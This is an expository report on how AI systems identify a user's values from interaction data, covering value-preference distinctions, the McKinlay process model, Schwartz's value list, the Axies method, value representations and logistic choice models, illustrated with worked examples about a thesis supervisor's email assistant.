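# Identifying a user's values and preferences from interaction data, and what this shows about alignment

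## Where value identification fits in aligning an AI system

Value identification is the part of AI alignment that covers the work of finding out what a person cares about and how they rank those concerns. An AI system that answers someone's email or books their travel needs a model of the user's priorities because it has to choose among actions the user never spelled out. Developers build this model from interaction data, which is everything the person does or says with the system: choices, corrections, stated reasons, conversation, ratings and records of use. The wider field, value alignment, aims to build systems whose behaviour fits people's values, and an accurate model of those values helps with this but is not enough on its own.

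*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an assistant that has its user's information and precedents but not the values behind them. The assistant handles a thesis supervisor's correspondence while she is away, and a student asks for an extension after a family emergency. The supervisor values consistency and has declined such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in her name and cites her rules. She would have granted this one, because in an emergency this severe her care for the student outweighs the rule.

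### Values, goals, preferences and the machinery that uses them

A *value* is something a person treats as important across situations. The supervisor values both consistency and care for students, and the priority she gives each can shift with the circumstances. A *goal* is a concrete end that someone pursues in a particular task to serve one or more values. The supervisor's goal might be to have every thesis in by June. Hegemann and colleagues point out that a goal does not necessarily reveal the value behind it. She may hold to the June deadline out of fairness to the students who met it, or because she wants her summer free, and these motives would lead her to treat a late request quite differently.

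A *preference* is a ranking of particular options or outcomes. For example, the supervisor prefers granting this student's extension to refusing it. Interaction data mostly record preferences, since people usually click on options rather than principles. Preferences carry information about values, but they also reflect habit, mood and mistaken beliefs. A refusal the supervisor sent on a bad afternoon looks the same in the archive as one she thought hard about. Researchers often overlook the difference between preferences and values. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on AI value alignment, which found that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them.

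A *reward function* is a rule that scores states or outcomes, and designers use it to represent what a person wants. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. In the standard formal setting, the Markov decision process, the system is in some state s (say, an unanswered email and what the assistant knows about its sender), takes an action a (grant, refuse or ask the supervisor), and moves to a new state s′ with a certain probability. The reward function gives that step a score R(s, a, s′). The policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over time, with later scores counting somewhat less.

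The assistant could match every precedent and still go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose it scores granting an extension, relative to refusing, as c × h − k, where h is the severity of the student's hardship from 0 to 10, c is the weight on care and k is the penalty for breaking the rule. It grants the extension when the score is positive. The supervisor has so far refused requests with severities of 1, 2 and 3. If c is 1, penalties of 5 and 20 both reproduce all three refusals. The family emergency has a severity of 8, so the assistant grants the extension with a penalty of 5 (8 − 5 = 3) but refuses it with a penalty of 20 (8 − 20 = −12). The supervisor's past decisions fit both reward functions equally well, so the assistant can't tell from them which one is hers.

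### The process model

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research literature and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process with two groups of activities. They call one group *value identification and operationalisation* and the other *value calibration*.

Identification covers how people express their values and how a system or its designers come to understand them. Operationalisation turns that understanding into something that guides decisions in a given context, such as a reward function, a rule or a design feature. McKinlay and colleagues group the two together because each depends on the other. People cannot operationalise a value they have not identified, and trying to do so often shows how poorly they understood it. For example, someone who writes the rule "check with the supervisor before refusing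 anyone who mentions an emergency" will soon have to ask what the supervisor counts as an emergency, which is again a question about her values.

Calibration begins once the system is in use, and consists of evaluating its behaviour, giving it feedback and adjusting it. Firt (2023) proposed calibration as a way to build trust, and McKinlay and colleagues extend the idea for two reasons. First, errors arise when people express values and machines learn them. Second, values and contexts change, sometimes very fast. For example, a social care robot may need to weigh values differently with a patient and with the patient's family, and have only the time it takes to move between two rooms to adjust. Other changes take months. A social media user who once wanted to be entertained may decide to protect their mental health, so a recommender that used to serve them well no longer does. How often a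 system should reassess its users remains an open question, partly because each reassessment requires their attention and reduces their privacy somewhat.

Work can move back from calibration to the earlier activities. When the supervisor returns, reads her sent mail and objects, her objection shows that something is wrong, but not where. The assistant may have misunderstood her priorities. It may have understood them but had a rule that failed to express them, or a policy that didn't use that understanding. Or her priorities may have changed since the assistant last had evidence of them. A better model of the supervisor would fix the first fault, and perhaps the last, but it would not fix a policy that doesn't use the model.

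### What the review covered

McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language computer science papers published through November 2023. The search returned 734 papers, of which 128 passed screening. They checked another 75 from the bibliographies and kept 44, for a total of 172. A single coder labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, grouped the labels into themes, and then read 85 of the papers in full. The team chose those 85 because they addressed implementation, leaving out papers on AI governance, the moral status of machines, or only one specific value.

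This selection limits what the review can show. Scopus omits most workshops and many computer science conferences, and the team did not look at the blogs and forums where industry practitioners discuss alignment. The literature relies heavily on Western ethics, and the reviewers, who are Western, say they did too. Papers also had to try to define value alignment to pass the full-text screening, which would have excluded a good user study that never defined the term.

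The review's November 2023 cut-off matters most for a reader in 2026, because research on aligning large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and assistants, has grown enormously since then. McKinlay and colleagues judge that the newer work is consistent with the problems they identified, but they base this on a selection of recent papers, not a second systematic search. They recommend repeating the review for the years since. Their map of the process depends little on the date, but their statements about what researchers have neglected are best read as a description of the field up to 2023.

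### The criticism of studies with people

The review criticises how researchers test value alignment. Most evaluations rely on simulations or theoretical proofs, and researchers tend to invent their own scenarios, so nobody can compare one method with another. Many scenarios are also too easy. In one that McKinlay and colleagues single out, an agent learns to throw a rubbish bag towards the bin and not into the path of another agent. The test confirms that the agent has learned the desired behaviour, but hardly anyone would prefer the alternative, so it cannot show whether the agent would respect a person's priorities when they differ from someone else's.

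McKinlay and colleagues cite five studies with human participants and find that the studies focused on modelling users' values and preferences. They call this an essential step, but one that "only approaches the value identification stage of the process". To assess alignment, an evaluator would have to examine the system in the contexts where it operates and have some way to validate the result. The studies mostly used participants as sources of data about their values and seldom asked them to judge what the system then did.

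Four of the five studies fit the description. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, used a negotiation game to separate what players wanted from what they thought other players wanted. Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) modelled users' preferences with utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Siebert and colleagues (2022) estimated how individuals rank values from their choices and the motivations they gave in a survey. Liscio and colleagues (2022) developed a method for finding the values that matter in a specific context.

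The fifth is a 2020 workshop paper by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, *Ethically Compliant Planning in Moral Autonomous Systems*, and it probably does not belong with the others. In two related papers, the same researchers take the moral requirements as given and ask how a system can satisfy them. They write the problem as maximising V(π) subject to ρ(π), where V(π) is the expected total reward of a policy and ρ(π) is a pass-or-fail test of the policy. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* demonstrates this with a simulated robot crossing a library under two duties, to operate quietly and to respect personal space. The designers set a penalty for neglecting each duty and a limit on the expected total penalty. The robot then takes a longer route and does 15.2% worse on the measure the researchers use. The demonstration involved no human participants.

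In the other paper, *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein report a user study in which experts in planning and robotics had to produce behaviour that met a set of moral requirements. The experts made fewer development errors and needed less time with the new method than with the simpler approach of modifying the decision-making model directly. The participants were developers trying out a tool, and the reported results concern their errors and speed, not their values. If the human part of the workshop paper was of the same kind, it is evidence about operationalisation, and McKinlay and colleagues' description is correct for four of the five studies. Their broader complaint still stands, because a usability test with developers does not check a system against its users' values either.

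The approach shows how much work remains after identification. Svegliato and colleagues warn that small changes to a system's objective can greatly change its behaviour. In the invented calculation above, with the rule-breaking cost at 20, the assistant has a correct belief about what the supervisor values but still wrongly refuses an emergency. Someone might respond by raising the weight on care from 1 to 7, but the assistant would then also grant the request with a severity of 3 (7 × 3 − 20 = 1), which the supervisor had refused. A separate constraint, such as a ban on refusing a reported emergency without asking her, would leave the rest of its behaviour mostly unchanged.

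McKinlay and colleagues mention two studies that went further. Sanneman and Shah (2023) found two dimensions of alignment between people's goals and an agent's reward function, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment. Nikolaidis and colleagues (2017) studied human-robot teams in which the robot could override the person's preference. Teams performed better when the robot adapted to how cooperative its partner was than when it just obeyed, though the study was about trust, not values. Interest in the user's judgement has grown since the review's cut-off, and Hegemann and colleagues built their questionnaire to measure whether users perceive a system as aligned, which is different from whether it is aligned.

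### Two meanings of "identification"

Some of the literature uses *identification* for a smaller task. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) call the whole process of learning people's values *value inference* and divide it into three steps. Identification establishes which values are relevant to a context. Estimation determines how each person prioritises those values, using both what they do and how they justify it. Aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for a group, and designers have to choose between staying close to the majority and limiting how far the result is from the most dissatisfied person's ranking.

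The division helps to locate mistakes. Liscio and colleagues imagine an online consultation on COVID-19 rules in which the estimated priorities of one participant, Amber, differ noticeably from those of the group. This may be because the list of values lacks something she cares about, or because the system has misread her behaviour. Amber may also dispute that she differs from the group, in which case the aggregation needs to be rechecked. Her software agent can investigate by asking her concrete questions, such as why she voted for a particular proposal.

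From here on, this report uses *value identification* broadly, to mean the stage of alignment that determines which values matter to a person and how that person prioritises them. *Value estimation* is the part of that stage that determines one person's priorities among values already listed. The report refers to what Liscio and colleagues call identification as listing the relevant values. Aggregation plays a small part when an assistant serves a single user, although the student who received the refusal might object that the supervisor was not the only person it affected.

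If the supervisor's assistant had listed care for students among her possible values but estimated its importance too low, a few more of her decisions, especially on severe cases, could have corrected the estimate. If it had never listed care, it would have had to explain those same decisions using the values it did list, perhaps as inconsistencies on her part.

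## Deciding which values matter and how to represent them

Before an assistant can estimate how much its user cares about something, its developers must decide what to estimate. For the thesis supervisor's assistant, they must decide whose values count, which situations the list of values should cover, how general its entries should be and what form the result should take. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later, because more data about the supervisor's decisions cannot make up for a missing value or a format that cannot represent an important distinction.

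Researchers often do not specify whose values an AI system should follow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 91% named no specific group. One exception is the 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. They acknowledged that the model had learned the stated preferences of one particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

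Even when a personal assistant has only one user, her records also reflect other people's priorities. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes an employee who values honesty and transparency and whose manager tells her to withhold some information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that learned from her emails to that client could mistake her employer's priorities for her own.

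People rank their values differently in different contexts. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. Some values hardly apply in some contexts. For instance, physical health is much less relevant than privacy to sharing information on social media. Developers can start from a general list of values and work out what each one means in their context, or build a new list for that context.

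### Schwartz's general list

The best-known general list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, some values support each other and others conflict, so he arranges them in a circle with similar motives next to each other and opposed motives on opposite sides. For someone who cares a lot about power and achievement, these often conflict with benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others.

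Schwartz originally listed ten values and later refined them into 19. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a study that used the Polish version of his questionnaire, sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (caring), benevolence (dependability), universalism (concern), universalism (nature), universalism (tolerance) |
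| Self-enhancement | achievement, power (dominance), power (resources), face (one's public image) |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, conformity (rules), conformity (interpersonal), tradition, humility |

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these with 57 statements, three for each value. Each statement describes a fictitious person of the respondent's gender, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one for universalism (nature): "It is important to her to care for nature." The respondent's score for each value is the average of its three ratings.

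Some people rate nearly everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average across the whole questionnaire from their score on each value, as *Value incoherence precedes value change* describes. Suppose two people both score 4.7 on benevolence (caring), but one averages 5.2 over all 57 statements and the other averages 3.6. Their adjusted scores are −0.5 and +1.1, so caring is among the first person's lower priorities and the second person's higher ones. The adjusted scores show each person's own priorities, which an assistant needs to know when two of its user's values conflict.

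Developers can start using a general list of values before they have any data about the user, and it may include values they would not have thought of, such as humility. It has also been tested far more than any list a single project could produce. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues, 2012) tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries and found that each related to beliefs and other outside measures in its own way, which supports splitting the original ten. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) examined answers from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of the questionnaire. The questionnaire gave reliable scores for 15 of the values in the great majority of cultural groups and for another two in most groups.

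But three statements per value is not many. Psychologists check such scores with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements meant for the same value, with 1 as the maximum. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, alpha ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism (nature). *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that it went as low as 0.43 in the Chinese sample of Schwartz and Cieciuch's study. A low alpha matters less for an average over thousands of people than for a single user's score, so an assistant should treat some of these 19 numbers as rough guesses.

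Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers using an older 21-statement version could distinguish only seven values across countries, and that comparing national averages might not be meaningful even for those seven. This would matter more to a company that wanted to set different defaults for Dutch and Spanish users than to an assistant that compares one person's priorities with each other.

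The more serious objection is that general values are too abstract to settle particular decisions. Tzeng and Dignum call Schwartz's theory a good starting point but say that it usually cannot link values to behaviour directly. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, and another opposes it because pollution harms the community. Both argue from concern for others, so an assistant could not infer from a high score on that value which side its user is on.

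The supervisor's case has the same difficulty. Her care for students fits benevolence (caring) well enough, but her consistency could be conformity (rules) if she thinks rules deserve obedience, universalism (concern) if she wants to treat all students equally, or benevolence (dependability) if she wants students to be able to rely on what she tells them. These values would lead to different replies when a student asks for an exception that she could offer to everyone.

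### Building a list from text: the Axies method

Liscio and colleagues developed Axies to produce a list of values for one context. A small group reads opinions that members of the public have written about that context and identifies the values behind them. Language-processing software selects which opinions the group sees and in what order, because there are tens of thousands, too many for the group to read.

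The opinions came from two Dutch consultations in spring 2020, in which citizens chose among policy options under the same constraints as the government and could explain their choices. One, about lifting COVID-19 restrictions, yielded 59,461 usable opinions, and the other, about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, yielded 3,221. One participant in the COVID-19 consultation wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again and wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." An annotator can infer that the writer values mental health, even though the text never mentions it.

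Each annotator begins alone, in a phase called *exploration*. The software has already turned every opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. After reading an opinion, the annotator can add a value, with a name and some keywords, or revise one already on their list. The software also represents each value as a list of 768 numbers, by combining the numbers for its name and keywords.

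It then has to pick the next opinion. For every unread opinion o, it calculates

d(o) = the smallest distance between o and anything in X,

where X contains the opinions the group has already seen and the values this annotator has already listed. It shows the annotator the opinion with the largest d(o), which is the one least like anything so far. If the group has read several complaints about loneliness, another one will have a small d(o), and the annotator is more likely to get something about bankruptcies. Annotators stop when a run of new opinions no longer changes their list.

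The annotators then meet for *consolidation*. The software pools their individual lists and shows them the two most similar values. They discuss whether the two are the same and merge them, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them unchanged before moving on to the next pair. At the end they write a *defining goal* for each value, which states what someone who holds it is trying to achieve. For economic prosperity in the COVID-19 list, it was "Being able to pay and afford what you need."

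### How well Axies worked

Six annotators, two policy experts and 72 crowd workers took part in the evaluation. The annotators, all researchers on topics related to values, formed two groups of three, and each group made a list of values for each context. Exploration took each annotator a little over an hour per context, and each consolidation took 105 to 120 minutes. The lists had 9 to 14 values each. The energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence, neither of which is among Schwartz's values.

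The policy experts rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. For both COVID-19 and energy decisions, they rated the values specific to that topic above those for the other topic and above Schwartz's original ten. This is the main evidence that Axies does what it was designed to do. It comes from only two raters, both graduate students with a background in technology and policy, who discussed their disagreements and then rated everything again.

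The crowd workers gave more mixed results. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values, and about as clear as the COVID-19 ones. But when they labelled 100 opinions from each context, they used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where those values applied. Agreement was low for every list, which Liscio and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of the task. An assistant that estimates values from what its user writes has to do much the same labelling, so this test is closer to its work than the clarity ratings.

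Liscio and colleagues also checked whether different annotators would arrive at the same list. They compared the two groups' lists by looking at which values the crowd workers had attached to the same opinions. Every value in one list overlapped with at least one in the other, but the researchers counted any overlap above zero and did not test this statistically. They did not compare Axies with a version that lacked the software either, so the study does not show how much the software's ordering of opinions contributes.

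The citizens wrote their opinions for a consultation but had no say in the lists of values drawn from them. Six highly educated people aged 20 to 35 interpreted the opinions. In their later overview of value inference, Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that Axies involves stakeholders "only passively", and recommend that a representative group take an active part and update the list over time.

Suppose the developers of the supervisor's assistant applied Axies to her sent mail about extensions. Annotators would find many refusals that mention deadlines and equal treatment, and they might well list fairness and consistency as values. They would probably miss her care for students in an emergency, since she has never had to write about one. Software that looks for unusual opinions can't find one that isn't in the archive. If someone showed the supervisor the list, though, she could quickly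 add the missing value.

### Four ways to represent priorities

Once there is a list, the developers need a format for the supervisor's priorities. Liscio and colleagues note that researchers typically use a ranking of values. A description in words is closer to how people talk, and numbers are easier for a system to calculate with. An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the assistant scores each possible reply from 0 to 10 on care for the student and on consistency:

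| Situation | Grant the extension | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | care 8, consistency 2 | care 1, consistency 9 |
| Mild cold | care 2, consistency 2 | care 1, consistency 9 |

A *ranking* puts care above consistency but does not show how much more care matters. If the assistant applies it strictly, so that consistency only breaks ties, it will grant both requests, and the supervisor might be appalled that a mild cold is enough for an extension. If the assistant applies it less strictly, the ranking no longer determines what to do.

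*Numerical weights* fill that gap by fixing how much of one value makes up for a loss in the other. With a weight of 0.6 on care and 0.4 on consistency, granting the emergency request scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 and refusing it scores 4.2, so the assistant grants it. For the cold, granting scores 2.0 and refusing still scores 4.2, so the assistant refuses. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the assistant would grant both requests, because granting would score 2.0 for the cold and refusing 1.8. Both sets of weights rank care first, but they lead to different replies about the cold.

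Representing values as weights requires an exchange rate for every conflict between them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that some conflicts have none. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. A single total for each option cannot represent that. Commitments that extend over time are also hard to represent when the total is a sum of scores for each step. If the supervisor promised a student an answer by Friday, the assistant can take the promise into account only if its description of the present situation includes what she said on Monday.

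A *vector* keeps a separate score for each value and does not add them up. In the emergency, granting has the scores (8, 2) and refusing has (1, 9). Neither is better on both values, so the assistant can recognize the conflict and ask the supervisor. It can still rule out some options. For example, if it could grant the extension and offer the same terms to anyone in an emergency, with scores of (8, 7), that would be better than simply granting it. But most interesting decisions involve a conflict, and an assistant that asked about each one would not save her much work. To decide for itself, it needs a further rule, such as a set of weights or a minimum score for care. A system can learn such vectors from data, which the next section covers.

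All the numerical formats also depend on someone judging that granting the extension deserves an 8 for care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that applying a concept such as helpfulness requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action helped, not just reading off an observable feature. The number leaves out that reasoning, so it is of little use when the supervisor and the assistant disagree about what care requires.

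A *description in words* can include the reasoning. The supervisor might write, "When something happens that a student could not have planned for, I want them to have one less thing to worry about." This helps with situations that nobody has scored, but it doesn't specify how much of one value to give up for another, and two readers may apply it differently.

| Representation | What it can express | What it cannot express |
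|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which value comes first | How large the gap is |
| Numerical weights | How much of one value makes up for a loss in another | Conflicts that have no exchange rate, and the reasons behind a trade-off |
| Vector of scores | Where the options conflict | Which option to choose in a conflict, without a further rule |
| Description in words | What a value means to this person, and why it matters | An exact trade-off, or a single reading that everyone shares |

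A more detailed representation of values is not always more useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a complete list of comparisons between all possible futures could express almost anything, but would be enormous and offer little guidance in a new situation. Reward functions and similar representations remain popular partly because they are compact.

### When two people rank privacy first

Anna and Ben, two invented users of the same assistant, both rank privacy first, convenience second and being sociable third. A scheduling company offers to arrange all their meetings automatically if the assistant uploads their calendars, including the names of everyone they meet. This would end most of the messages and calls they get about appointments.

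Anna takes privacy to mean being left alone. Liscio and colleagues mention this as one of two common meanings; the other is control over who collects, uses and passes on information. Anna would accept the offer because it means fewer interruptions, and she does not much mind if a company knows when she sees her dentist. Ben thinks of privacy as control over information, so he would turn the offer down and put up with the phone calls.

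The ranking is accurate for both Anna and Ben, but it permits opposite actions. Adding weights would not help the assistant decide, however well they were estimated, because Anna and Ben could both put 70% on privacy and mean different things by it. A vector would help only if it had separate entries for solitude and control of information, and someone would have to notice the difference before adding them.

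### Describing values in words: Moral Graph Elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to draw out such meanings by having a chatbot based on GPT-4 interview people about what matters to them. They called the method *Moral Graph Elicitation*.

They define values more narrowly than most researchers do, as criteria people use to make choices that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open, and may also look for a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes. The interview therefore focuses on what people pay attention to when they make choices that matter to them.

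Participants chose one of three contentious questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If they replied with a slogan, the interviewer could ask what good it was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. The result was a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards about honesty, each with a different focus: how strong the evidence for a claim is, how a listener might misunderstand, and whether the words feel true to the person saying them.

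Cards would distinguish Anna from Ben. Hers might list times of day when nobody can reach her, and his might list who would hold a copy of his data and whether he could have it deleted. Although neither card contains a number, Ben's would give an assistant a good reason to turn down the scheduling company.

The rest of the method combines many people's cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. When most agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. Together, the values and arrows form the *moral graph*. A trial with 500 people, representative of the US in age, sex and political affiliation, produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant needed 15 minutes. About 97% arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process.

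These results show that people recognise themselves in the cards, but the trial did not check whether the cards predict what people choose. Klingefjord and colleagues also found that participants approved cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time), which they take as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could equally mean that people approve of most things that sound wise. The software had also selected cards similar to each participant's own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story from GPT-4 might have swayed people's judgements of wisdom, and they had not yet tested a model trained on the graph.

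Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) later used the method in *Full-Stack Alignment* to argue that values described in words need a structured format. In their example of unstructured text, a student asks an AI system that has been told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could supply the answers, refuse, or explain the underlying concepts, and could call any of these helpful. The authors think values cards do better because the format limits what can count as a value and ties it to actual choices. They concede that such structured approaches are still mostly theoretical, and their assessment is not independent, since all three creators of the method are among the paper's core contributors. Plain text is also less risky for a personal assistant, because the user can object when the assistant misreads her.

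### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Most alignment researchers collect people's preferences instead of describing values directly in any of these formats. They typically ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, and they train the system to produce what people prefer. In the review by Smart and colleagues, 79% of the papers did not define values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and only 9% based values on principles.

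These percentages describe one branch of the field. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, including the main early works on training models with human feedback, and chose from the papers that cited them. Researchers who cite work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences themselves. Some of the coding was also uncertain. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between annotators of about 85%, but the rates in their table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75.1% on whether it defined values. The broad pattern probably holds for this branch of research, but the exact figures are less reliable.

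Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the fullest case against treating values and preferences as equivalent. A preference only ranks one option above another, and it can mean that a person tends to choose the option, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. People usually construct preferences from their reasons and values when they face a choice. A system that records only the resulting preferences will have trouble predicting what people would endorse when the options are new, as they often are for an assistant.

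Edelman and colleagues add that the same preference can come from different motives. Someone who puts their career ahead of their relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure from others, and the recorded choice looks the same. They also argue that nobody can collect preferences without some theory of values. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so a researcher who wants to know whether a person values integrity must already understand that a choice between honesty and kindness would be informative.

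The practical case for using preferences is that they are much easier to obtain than values. People can say within seconds which of two emails they would rather send, while a values card takes a long conversation to produce. Liscio and colleagues note that direct questions about values often get incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not reflect how people behave. McKinlay and colleagues accepted preferences as a viable expression of values when choosing papers for their review. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward function from preferences can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

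The reply justifies using preferences as evidence about values, which is also how Hegemann and colleagues see them, but the two are still different. The difference matters more the further the assistant goes beyond the choices it has seen. If it only has to pick the politer of two drafts, the supervisor's past picks are probably enough. If it is allowed to refuse a student on her behalf, it also needs to know what her past refusals were meant to protect.

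## Estimating priorities from choices and stated reasons

To use a preference as evidence about a value, an assistant has to assume something about how a person's priorities produce their choices, including their mistakes. This assumption is called a *choice model*. People do not always pick the option that best fits their priorities, because they get distracted, misjudge the options or find two of them almost equally good. The choice model determines how much the assistant should learn from each choice.

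### The logistic choice model

The standard choice model gives the probability that someone picks option A over option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options for that person. The *rationality parameter* β expresses how reliably the person picks the option they prefer. The formula is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward, and it turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises towards 1 as A gets better, so the model expects most mistakes when the options are close. Someone with a β of 0 chooses by tossing a coin, and someone with a very large β almost always picks the better option.

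Suppose a delivery robot's developers know that its user cares about speed and quiet, but not which matters more to her. They consider two hypotheses, which they think are equally likely before seeing any choices. Under "speed-first", she weights speed at 0.8 and quiet at 0.2, and under "quiet-first" the weights are reversed. The robot then offers her option A, which is fast but noisy (1 for speed, 0 for quiet), and option B, which is slow but quiet (0 for speed, 1 for quiet).

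If she is speed-first, A is worth 0.8 to her and B is worth 0.2, a difference of 0.6. With β at 2, the probability that she picks A is the logistic function of 1.2, or about 0.77. If she is quiet-first, the difference is −0.6 and the probability is about 0.23. She picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to her choice, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability that she is speed-first becomes

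(0.5 × 0.77) / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.77.

If she picks A again, the same calculation starts from 0.77 and gives 0.92. The table shows how the result depends on her choices and on the value of β that the developers assume.

| Her choices | Probability of speed-first, β = 2 | Probability of speed-first, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| A, A | 0.92 | 0.998 |
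| A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With β at 5, one choice shifts the developers' estimate of a user's priorities more than two choices do with β at 2. Developers who overestimate how carefully the user chooses will therefore become confident too early.

A choice helps the developers distinguish between the hypotheses only when the hypotheses give it different probabilities. If the robot offered her one delivery that was both fast and quiet and another that was neither, both hypotheses would give the same probability of her picking the first, so the developers would learn nothing from her choice.

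### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

The same model covers choices among more than two options. The probability that someone picks option c is e^(βR(c)) divided by the sum of that expression over all available options. With two options, this reduces to the formula above. Researchers can treat different kinds of behaviour as choices if they can specify the alternatives.

In a *comparison*, the alternatives are the two options that the system showed. In a *demonstration*, the user steers the robot herself, and the alternatives are all the routes she could have taken. In a *correction*, the robot sets off on a fast road past her neighbours' bedrooms and she redirects it to a back lane, in effect choosing the lane over the road. With the numbers above and β at 2, one such correction would lower the probability that she is speed-first from 0.5 to 0.23. For demonstrations and corrections,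 the developers have to guess the alternatives, and they will misread her if, for example, she took the noisy road because she didn't know about the lane.

Methods that learn from demonstrations belong to *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high total reward under a given reward function, while the inverse version looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The main difficulty, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. The same problem arose with the supervisor's refusals. Researchers therefore add a further requirement. *Maximum entropy* methods, for instance, apply the many-option version of the logistic model to whole sequences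 of actions and choose the reward function that makes the observed sequences most probable.

Demonstrations also reveal little about options that the person never takes. If someone always chooses *a* when *a*, *b* and *c* are available, any reward function that scores *a* highest fits the data. That function may rank *b* and *c* in the wrong order, which would matter when *a* is unavailable.

*Preference-based reward learning* uses comparisons instead. People see pairs of options, or pairs of *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions), and indicate which they prefer. The system adjusts its reward function to make those answers probable. For each answer it pays a penalty of

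−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability it gave to the first option and y is 1 if the person preferred that option and 0 if they preferred the second. If the person preferred the first option and the system had given it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the system had given it 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Most of this work leaves out β and calls the result the Bradley-Terry model. This costs nothing when the system is free to choose the scale of the rewards, because doubling all of them has the same effect as doubling β.

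Comparisons can cover mediocre and bad options as well as the best ones, but they require someone to answer questions. A system can collect demonstrations by watching people do what they would have done anyway.

### When choices and reasons conflict

Even a perfect choice model cannot separate values that lead to the same choice. Asking people for their reasons can help, but a reason is hard to interpret when it doesn't match the choice. For example, someone might vote for a solar-panel subsidy that most supporters defend on environmental grounds, then write only about the cost.

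Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of dealing with such conflicts in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. Both papers use the energy-policy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân that also supplied opinions for Axies. In it, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing, for a total of 3,229 explanations.

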